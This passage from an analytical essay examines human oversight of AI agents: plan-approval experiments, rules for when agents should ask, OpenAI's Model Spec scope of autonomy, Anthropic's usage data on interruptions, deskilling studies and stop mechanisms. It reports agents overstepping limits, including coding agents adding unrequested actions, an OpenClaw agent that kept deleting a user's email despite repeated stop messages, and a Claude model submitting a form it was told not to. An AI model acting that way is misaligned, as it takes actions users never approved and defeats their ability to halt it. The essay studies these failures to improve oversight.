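Editing also damaged good plans. With automatic execution, correct results on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% when participants could change the plan. Participants deleted steps 394 times but added them only 183 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have cut details that the agent needed. The average decline in plan quality overstates the damage, because three of the six plans started at the top of the scale and could only go down, but the drop in correct results on the alarm task is harder to discount.

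Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration than those who simply received one. They were also less confident in the plan, and the group with no control at all was the most confident.

### Why editing did not correct trust

He and colleagues found that working on a plan didn't make people more critical of it, though they had expected it to have that effect, much as debugging does. Among participants who received the three faulty plans and couldn't change them, 79% to 97% said they trusted the plans, depending on the task and the group. People who could edit were no better at telling good plans from bad ones. The likely reason is that the plans looked right, since they were orderly and covered most of the request. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)" and realised only later that a couple had needed another look.

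People with more experience with automatic assistants tended to be worse at judging whether the execution had succeeded, but the correlation was weak (−0.195).

The trust score is also flawed, because it compares people's trust in the plan with an expert rating of the plan rather than with the outcome. In the group that controlled nothing, 79% trusted the credit card plan. The score counted this as a mistake because the plan was rated only 3, yet the agent repaid the debt correctly in 78% of runs. In the same group, 81% trusted the Japan plan. The score counted this as good judgement, although the trip came out wrong 94% of the time.

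Two other features of the design may make people look worse than they are. The fault in the currency plan was a quirk of the software, and someone who had half forgotten the tutorial would see nothing wrong with a step to buy euros and sell dollars. The three tasks rated riskier in a pilot study were also the three with faulty plans, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of higher risk.

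### Do newer agents keep to their plans?

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Even with a top-scoring plan, it got about a third of the tasks wrong. In nearly half of those failures it didn't produce a valid action at some step, and in nearly half it filled in a wrong detail. Coding agents now work for hours, which they couldn't do if they failed at that rate. The accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but people's habit of trusting a plan because it reads well depends less on the model.

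Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found a similar habit among experienced users. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, they interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. These developers restricted the agent in advance, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They also took two shortcuts. They treated the plan as what Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), discussing the interviews in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. They also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Someone who relies on both shortcuts checks the plan and the test results but not the agent's work in between.

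Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as efficient rather than perfect oversight. All three work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 people they interviewed. A sample that small can show that a habit exists but not how common it is. Still, the interviewees were heavy users at well-resourced companies, and beginners are probably no more sceptical.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a plan predicts what an agent does, using 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix reported bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and test the patch. The plan was only text in the agent's instructions, so nothing forced the agent to follow it. Its influence may fade as files and error messages accumulate, and in long runs an early instruction can drop out of the model's context altogether.

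They scored how closely each run followed the plan as

(A · B · C)^(1/3)

A is the share of planned phases that took place, and B is the share that first occurred in the right order relative to one another. C is the number of planned phases divided by the total number of planned and unplanned phases. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops without testing has A = 0.5, B = 0.5 and C = 1, which gives 0.63. An agent that completes all four phases in order and then opens a pull request that nobody asked for has A = 1, B = 1 and C = 4/5, which gives 0.93.

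That ranking makes sense as a measure of careful bug fixing, but it may be backwards as a measure of whether the agent respected an approval. The first agent did less than the person agreed to, while the second took an action outside the project folder that the person had never considered.

The four models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug. DeepSeek-V3 stayed within the planned phases but left some out or changed their order. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added work of its own, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by 13% on average. The models generally fixed more bugs when they followed the plan, so the departures weren't usually improvements.

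These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the plans came from the software's designers rather than from a user who had approved them. But a user-approved plan usually also reaches the model as text. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan to the agent every five steps, it departed from the plan less often and fixed more bugs.

They also found that a poor plan did more harm than no plan, and that adding sensible phases early on could lower success if the additions didn't suit the model's usual way of working. The use of GPT-3.5-turbo therefore probably doesn't fully explain why participants damaged good plans, since an edit that looks like an improvement to the person making it can also make a newer agent perform worse.

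In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers who took planning seriously put most of their supervision into that stage so that less would be necessary later. They had agents look for hidden assumptions and missing details, and some had several agents work on the plan and used their disagreements to find gaps. They also kept the plan in view throughout the run because, as one developer said, agents were "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

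This should help with the problem of plausible plans. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before they have formed their own. A developer who has already argued about the plan has a view of their own to compare it with. But none of these studies repeats the two-by-two experiment with a newer model, so it is unclear how much better this kind of planning works than skimming a plan and approving it.

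### A step fails after the approval

Even a careful reader approves a plan without knowing everything the agent will find out. In the Japan task, "choose an itinerary" was a good step, but nobody reading it could have known which itinerary the agent would choose.

The credit card errand makes a useful example. The user wants to repay 12,000 dollars of debt from a particular savings account and then see what is still owing. Suppose she approves a plan with three steps: look up the debt, transfer 12,000 dollars, check the remaining bill. Then the transfer fails. (The failure and everything after it are invented.)

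The agent could try again, and her approval covers a retry once the agent has made sure that the first attempt had no effect. The retry would be the same step with the same account and amount, but she agreed to only one payment. If the first transfer went through and only the bank's confirmation got lost, a second would take another 12,000 dollars. The agent can check the balance to find out, without bothering her.

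Now suppose the money hasn't moved, because the bank caps transfers at 10,000 dollars a day. The agent could instead send 10,000 dollars today and 2,000 tomorrow, which keeps to the right account and total. That is harmless if the card payment is due next week, but it costs her a late fee if the payment is due tonight. Or the agent could take the missing 2,000 dollars from her current account and finish today. But she named the savings account, perhaps because her rent leaves the current account in the morning. She faced neither choice when she approved the plan, so her approval doesn't settle whether the agent should do either.

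Finally, the agent could widen the task by asking the bank to raise the daily limit or by taking out a small loan to cover the gap. Either would get the debt repaid on time, but she approved neither. A higher limit would leave her savings more exposed after the errand is over, and a loan would replace one debt with another.

People normally agree to a plan on the understanding that certain things are true, and their approval becomes doubtful when a new fact would have given them a reason to decide differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition likewise ties a system's behaviour to people's reasons. Her "yes" is therefore poorly described as approval of the goal, which would allow all of the agent's options, including the loan, or as approval of only the listed steps, which would let the agent do nothing except retry.

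### When should the agent ask again?

The most cautious rule is for the agent to ask the user whenever it leaves the plan, but this would soon have the user answering prompts all day again. All four models in the bug-fixing runs left the plan in some way, often for trivial reasons.

A second possibility is for the AI to ask for consent only when an action would exceed a fixed limit. The user might allow payments only from the savings account, up to 12,000 dollars in total, with everything finished by tomorrow evening. The two-day transfer would then go ahead, while using the current account or the loan would need her consent. But limits only cover problems that somebody thought of in advance. These limits would allow the two-day transfer even if the payment was due tonight. In the Lisbon trip, the connection through Madrid broke no limit because the total was 688 euros and the limit was 700.

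The agent could also weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of an interruption. It should ask when

r · q · L > c

Here q is the probability that the user would refuse the new course, L is what she loses if the agent goes ahead, c is the cost of interrupting her, and r is the probability that she notices the problem when asked. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that she would object to the two-day transfer, the late fee is 40 dollars, and an interruption costs her the equivalent of 2 dollars. If she always notices the problem when asked (r = 1), asking is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 dollars, which is more than the 2-dollar cost, so the agent should ask.

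That calculation is only as accurate as the agent's guess about what she wants. If it puts the chance of an objection at 2%, asking is worth 80 cents and the agent carries on without asking. An agent that has misunderstood her will often see no reason to ask, even though that is when she most needs to be asked. The result also depends on r. If she noticed problems only 13.6% of the time, like the testers who answered Claude Code's prompts, asking would be worth about $1.09, too little to justify the interruption. She would probably notice problems more often when asked one unusual question about her own money.

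The last rule is to write down what the plan assumes, for instance that the savings account allows a transfer of 12,000 dollars in one day, and to ask when an assumption turns out to be false. This would have caught the switch to Madrid, since the plan assumed that a direct flight was available. However, the agent usually writes the list and may leave out whatever it takes for granted. Some developers have a second agent look for flaws in the plan, which should make the list longer.

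Fixed limits on money and accounts, plus a short list of assumptions, would handle most of the credit card example with few interruptions. When the agent does ask the user a question, it has to include enough information for the user to decide. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it can be effectively impossible to find out why an agent modified a plan. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank's message about the daily cap is hard information, and the agent's explanation for wanting to split the payment is soft.

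### Judgement where the instructions run out

OpenAI has tried to turn such rules into instructions for its models. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave, requires agents to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy". In the October 2025 edition, this scope should settle which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money or time spent), and when the agent must pause. The agent may not go beyond the scope even for the user's benefit. If it can't finish the task within the scope, or could do much better with a wider one, it has to ask. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that people get used to confirming everything.

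The edition of 29 October 2026 gives more attention to judgement. Its foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes as understanding what people want and value, and acting sensibly where that understanding is incomplete. For example, a model comparing job offers may assume that the user still cares about predictable hours because she once said so, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it.

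*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, in which the blogger thezvi compares the two editions, quotes the reasoning behind the change. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in situations nobody foresaw, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI therefore wants the model to raise overlooked consequences with the user and help her think, without treating its prediction of her decision as a decision she has already made.

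This freedom applies only within the agreed limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes the new edition's example of a business trip to London. The agent proposes a budget of 4,000 dollars and a deadline of 24 hours, and may not exceed either, even in the user's interest.

A vague instruction doesn't widen the agent's limits. In another example, a user tells the agent to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The agent may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. In a third example, the agent may pay a supplier's regular bills under $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the supplier's bank details have changed. The payment is still within the limit, but the user gave permission assuming the money would go to the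 same supplier.

For the credit card errand, these examples rule out the loan and allow a retry after checking the balance. They help less with the two-day transfer. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, and the complaint is fair here. Inventing a death is a lie whatever the user has authorised, and changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. Paying 2,000 dollars one day late is neither dishonest nor suspicious, and the right answer depends on a due date that the agent may not have looked up. Since a late payment is harder to correct than an assumption in a comparison of job offers, the agent should find out the due date and ask whether the delay would cost anything.

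The new edition also moves the principle of controlling side effects from the root level, which neither users nor developers can override, to the user level, which an explicit instruction can override. A user tired of the questions can therefore tell the agent to ignore side effects. thezvi regrets the change, though users could already authorise a lot by agreeing to a wide scope.

OpenAI accepts that its current models do not yet fully follow the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Besides limiting the payment card, a company can have its accounting software compare the supplier's bank details with last month's and stop the payment if they have changed, even if the agent doesn't notice.

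## Watching and interrupting: how supervision changes with experience

A person can also skip the prompts, let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Live supervision suits an agent that keeps changing course, because the person can object to a change as it happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analyses millions of interactions, is the fullest record of how people do this. For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, which it divided into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

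Most turns leave little to watch, since the median lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest turns are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

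Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that beginners who approve each action have little reason to interrupt, because they can object when asked for approval. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The company takes this as a sign of "active monitoring", possibly by people who have learned when to intervene. It argues that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to notice trouble and step in, rather than require them to approve every action.

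Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so people who wanted automatic approval had to change the setting first. The curves may also partly compare different people. They cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and even the earliest needed to average nearly five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out. People who use a coding agent that much may have supervised it differently from the start.

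Anthropic also examined single tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified the calls and judged that a person was involved in some way in 87% of those on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. This may be because step-by-step approval is less practical in a long task, or because complex tasks come mostly from experienced users. The percentages may be too high, since Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude sometimes saw a person's involvement where there was none. They also leave out any review that customers do later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

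Interrupting an agent helps only while harm can still be prevented or undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a late interruption usually means only some rework. But that is still eight calls in every 1,000, and someone who is only watching gets no warning before they happen. Live supervision also requires the agent to stop when told to, and in 2026 one agent did not.

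### Questions from the agent

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason why work stopped. These were the most common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
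| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic considers these questions a form of oversight and trains its models to ask them.

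An agent can ask the person a question when a new choice comes up, which plan approval does not allow. In the invented credit card errand, the useful question was whether the user minded paying the last 2,000 dollars a day late, and nobody could have asked it until the bank refused the transfer. When the agent asks, the person also does not have to watch for the problem.

But the agent decides when to ask and what to offer. After the direct flight to Lisbon sold out, it could have asked the traveller to choose between Madrid and a flight on Wednesday. She would have made the choice herself, but without learning that another 50 euros would buy a better connection. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may account for some of the stops. A count of questions also leaves out the dangerous cases, in which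 the agent should have asked but didn't.

### Who decides what

The February figures measure how often people step in, but not what they decide. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), published in June, covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed every meaningful decision in each session, classified it as planning (the goal, the approach and the standard for finished work) or execution (such as which files to edit or which commands to use), and attributed it to either the user or Claude.

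Suppose an accountant wants Claude to write a script that matches invoices to payments. She decides to match them by reference number and to ignore differences under one euro, and Claude decides to flag duplicates, so she makes two of the three planning decisions. Claude picks the programming language, writes the code and chooses the test command, while she chooses which file to save the result in, so she makes one of the four execution decisions.

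On average, Claude Code users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Planning and execution are therefore fairly separate in practice, but the division differs somewhat from Fama and Jensen's because users do much of the proposing themselves instead of only approving.

The classifier has to assign each decision to either the user or Claude, even when Claude suggested an approach and the user merely agreed. If such cases count as the user's, 70% overstates how much people shape the work. The percentage also counts all decisions equally, so choosing a file name can count as much as choosing to delete a table. The classifier has no access to what the user thought or discussed with a colleague, and its answers are hard to check because many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. Anthropic also left out sessions that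 run without a user present, where people presumably decide less.

The same study relates success to how well people know the field they are working in. Claude rated each user's expertise from how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user or Claude more often corrected the other. The rating depends on the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests.

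Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else.

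Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value, month and subject, so the gap probably isn't due to experts choosing easier work. But the comparison is somewhat circular, because Claude rated both expertise and outcome from the same transcript. A user whose session goes badly gets corrected more and may look like a novice for that reason.

Experts also let the agent do more per prompt, so the people best able to judge its work have more to review each time. A typical expert prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a typical novice prompt.

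### The operator who no longer operates

If success depends on what the person knows, it matters whether supervising an agent preserves that knowledge. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that supervising a machine tends to destroy the supervisor's knowledge. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation because something unusual has gone wrong, but the operator has had no practice. Physical skills fade without use, and knowledge is hard to recall unless people use it often. People also need to act and see what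 happens to gain that knowledge in the first place. Someone who takes over suddenly also doesn't know enough about what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this.

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have. Many of today's expert supervisors of coding agents likewise learned to program before agents existed.

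Watching an automated plant is hard. Vigilance experiments found that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The computer also makes decisions faster than the operator can check them and takes more into account, so the operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what basis a human should accept or reject these decisions if the plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, and she called the operator's monitoring task impossible.

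The half-hour limit doesn't carry over well to coding agents, where the problem is too much activity rather than too little. Turns in the June data averaged 2,400 words, which take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute, while the median turn in the February study lasted 45 seconds. That gap is too wide to be explained by comparing a mean with a median. For such cases, Bainbridge advised making the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient, but makers of agents have mostly done the opposite.

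Mitchell and colleagues applied the argument to AI agents in August 2026 with the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs to know the field, keep track of what the agent is doing and question it. People who work through an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence or solve problems themselves, so these abilities weaken, and newcomers to a field may never acquire them.

AI agents add a feedback loop that the plants Bainbridge described did not have. Developers often train and evaluate models on users' reactions. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts the approval as a success, the next model gets better at producing plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a possibility and have not measured it.

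One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of many steps at once. This difference may make it harder for people to adapt, but it doesn't explain why they would fail to. The paper is a position paper, so its argument relies on other people's evidence that using AI weakens skills.

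### How good is the evidence on loss of skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before it arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

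A drop of six percentage points is large, but the study had no control group. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have contributed to the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

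The Norwegian trial is somewhat better evidence, because it was planned in advance and withdrew the AI after doctors had used it. But it doesn't rule out a decline in experienced doctors' results, because its margin of error includes both a slight improvement and a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI also hadn't improved their results, so they may never have come to rely on it.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Bainbridge had expected both manual and cognitive skills to suffer. The research on pilots is relevant to supervising an agent because a person who interrupts one needs the same cognitive skills.

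In programming, the evidence is strongest for skills that people fail to acquire. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Anthropic reported that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster. Anthropic has little commercial reason to publish such a result, and both researchers also co-wrote its February usage study.

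People also understand a piece of code less well if an agent wrote it. In Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), *(Im)Paired Programming*, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe, half with an agent that edited their code and half with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users produced more accurate programs but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. The seven agent users who accepted changes file by file scored 0.777 on comprehension, and the six who accepted everything automatically scored 0.615. The file-by-file group had also known more to begin with, but still understood less than the average chatbot user.

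Experienced people may be affected as well. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, 2026) tested 35 students, academics and developers on code they had written themselves and code they had generated by prompting. Participants solved a comprehension task 20% faster in their own code and found 11% more of the faults planted in it.

The largest experiments used simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which was then removed without warning. In the first experiment, those who had used AI got 57% of the last three problems right, compared with 74% for those who had not. This experiment may have exaggerated the gap by screening out more weak participants from the group without AI. A second experiment, with a fairer screening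 test and 585 people in the final sample, found a smaller gap, with 71% right for those who had used AI and 77% for the others.

In that second experiment, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, and those who had asked for hints scored 76%. They had chosen how to use it, so the gap may reflect differences between the people rather than the method. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the drop more likely comes from missed practice and less willingness to try.

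Together, these studies support Mitchell and colleagues' claim about beginners much better than their claim about experts. They also suggest that, even without any lasting loss of skill, a supervisor who understands only part of the code has less to go on when deciding whether to interrupt.

### Can interruption rates settle it?

Among the warning signs that Mitchell and colleagues propose to track is a supervisor who disagrees with the agent less and less over time. Claude Code's users interrupted more as they gained experience, which seems to favour Anthropic's reading. But an interruption is only one way to disagree. Users who see prompts can also refuse them, and in Anthropic's later data they refused 3%. If a turn contains three prompts and each refusal is independent of the others, the chance of at least one refusal is

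1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%

That is about as often as experienced users interrupt. With ten prompts in a turn, the figure is 26%. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from a later period and the number of prompts varies. But it shows that people could switch from approving to interrupting, interrupt more often than before, and still object less often overall.

Many interruptions also require little understanding. About a third supply context or a correction, and a correction can contain very little detail. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real coding sessions, found that developers rarely explained what was wrong in the code. They often sent messages such as "still not working" and left the diagnosis to the assistant. Someone who can no longer find the fault can still send such messages, and may need to send them more often.

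Anthropic interprets both increases and decreases in how often people step in as good signs. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company presents this as people getting better results with less need to step in. Both interpretations may be right, since the agent improving over those months is separate from a user gaining experience. But if either change can be a good sign, the rate alone can't distinguish good supervision from bad.

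The usage data don't show how many mistakes users let pass without interrupting. Measuring this would require planting errors in agents' work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and comparing how many errors new and experienced users catch, ideally over several months. The paid testers who missed most of the dangerous commands faced such a test, but at a prompt and within a single session. The data show that many experienced users remain present enough to intervene, but not how well they supervise, especially in the rare 45-minute turns, which hardly affect an average dominated by short ones.

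### Making oversight better work

Besides planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies such as having people record their own view before they see the agent's, rotating them between tasks, and requiring them to do some of the work without AI. Bainbridge had similarly proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. However, people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, students who used the agent recognised that they understood less but still wanted to use it again.

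Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied what the job is like over a longer period. Eight tutors on a German university statistics course spent three months reviewing conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. They reviewed the conversations afterwards rather than live, but they faced a similar problem of staying attentive to a machine's work.

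The tutors found the job manageable but repetitive and rather pointless. One called it time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review;
- a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors;
- comments on the tutors' own feedback;
- a way to save conversations for later;
- messages to students;
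- a revision of the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback so far.

The filter and the sharing page helped tutors most. The filter let them focus on conversations that interested them, and sharing gave them a sense of community. They also liked getting comments and seeing the assistant change, but wanted both to happen more often. Tutors were less interested in saving and messaging, although some used messages to intervene more directly.

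Even so, the tutors didn't know whether their work made a difference, because their feedback had changed the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for this. An interface also couldn't settle what the assistant should do. The tutors noticed that they were giving contradictory feedback and asked for a common standard, which only the people responsible for the course could provide.

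The study covered eight tutors over about three weeks, with no comparison group, so it can't establish how much each change helped. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not whether they caught more mistakes. A filter that lets people pick the interesting conversations could lead them to catch a smaller share of mistakes if the worst errors are in the dull ones. Someone who supervises a coding agent live has one advantage over the tutors, which is that an interruption takes effect at once.

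### Beginners who never see the prompts

These usage figures all date from before automatic approval became the default. The February data end in early 2026. Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March, near the end of the period covered by the June study, and made it the default for many users only in August. The 20% and 40% therefore describe people who chose to turn the prompts off.

The change affects beginners most. In Anthropic's account, people start by approving each action and shift to monitoring as they learn what the agent does and when they need to step in. New users now typically start with automatic approval. The automatic check protects them from many dangerous commands, and those who would have approved the prompts without reading them lose little protection. But those who would have read the prompts also lose a chance to learn how the agent works, and they would need that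 knowledge to judge when to interrupt it.

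## Two incidents of 2026: an agent that did not stop and an act found two months late

Knowing when to interrupt an agent doesn't help if the interruption has no effect. Summer Yue ran into this problem in February 2026, when an agent started deleting her email. Yue directs work at Meta on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that can work around the clock for its user.

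### Three minutes of stop messages

OpenClaw ran on Yue's Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and she sent it messages from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, so she gave it her main inbox. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

The main inbox was much larger. According to Yue, the software had to compress the agent's record of the conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent then began clearing the inbox without showing her a plan.

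A screenshot she published covers the next three minutes. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what was going on. Among its commands was a note about a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything from before 15February, only about a week earlier, except messages on a keep list. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, and another note said to keep looping until everything old was gone.

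Yue ran to the Mac mini. She later wrote to the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes (running programs) on the computer (The Daily Star, *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*). TechBriefly (2026) puts the loss at about 200 emails. The commands moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she could probably recover most of them.

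Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Yue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the account to her, and PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that none of it happened. It seems unlikely that she invented the story, since it embarrassed her professionally. She told one critic that she had made a "rookie mistake" and had become overconfident.

### How an agent can lose an instruction

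*When OpenClaw cleans your email inbox, and you cannot stop it* describes a model's context window as a kind of running log. Before each step, the agent's software gives the model this log, which contains the user's instructions, the emails read so far, and the commands already run and their results. The log has a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

When the log gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. From then on, the model receives the summary instead of the original words. A reasonable summary of a long session about an inbox might be "The user wants old mail cleared out, except for messages on the keep list", which leaves out the condition that the agent should only make suggestions.

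Some illustrative numbers show why the toy inbox gave no warning. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 1,000. A test inbox with 50 emails uses a quarter of the window, so compaction never happens. An inbox with 5,000 emails contains 25 times as much text as the window can hold. If the software compacts the log 25 times, and the instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each time, the chance that it survives them all is

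0.95²⁵ ≈ 28%

Yue's weeks of testing may therefore have shown that the agent was good at sorting email, but not that it would remember to wait during a longer task.

Compaction is a plausible cause, but CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw, notes that the public evidence doesn't independently confirm it. When Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered her rule, it answered that it did and had violated it. That answer seems to contradict the compaction explanation, but her question had just repeated the rule, and a model can agree with an accusation without having any record of the original instruction. It's also possible that the instruction was still in the context window and the model failed to follow it.

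### A request and a limit

Either way, only the model's compliance with its instructions protected Yue's emails from deletion. A model can fail to follow an instruction in its context window, but the surrounding software can enforce a limit on what it does, like the one on the traveller's payment card. If the agent had had read-only access to the mailbox, Gmail would have blocked the delete command whatever the model remembered.

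To make a request harder to lose, the software can keep the user's instructions in a part of the log that it never compacts, or repeat them every few steps. Repetition helped the bug-fixing agents that Liu and colleagues studied keep to their plans. But a model can break an instruction that it still has. In one test, Anthropic told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

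Limits also make an agent less useful, since one that can only read an inbox can't tidy it. One solution is for the agent to read the mail and list proposed deletions, for Yue to approve the list, and for a separate program to delete only the messages on it. She might still skim a list of 200 emails and approve some bad choices, as people do with other approvals, but neither the agent nor the program could delete anything she hadn't approved.

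### What a working stop needs

The approval rule and the stop messages failed separately. Even if the agent had forgotten to ask, a working stop would have saved most of the emails. Such a stop has four requirements:

- **Notice:** a person or a monitoring program detects the problem while there is still something to save.
- **A channel:** the person can send the stop from wherever they are.
- **Priority:** the stop takes effect at once, without waiting for the current task to finish.
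- **Enforcement outside the model:** software that the model doesn't control ends the run or cuts off its access.

Yue noticed the problem quickly and could message the agent from her phone. But her messages had no priority and could not force it to stop, because they arrived as ordinary conversation, if they reached the model at all before the task ended. She could force the agent to stop by killing the processes on the Mac mini, but only at the computer.

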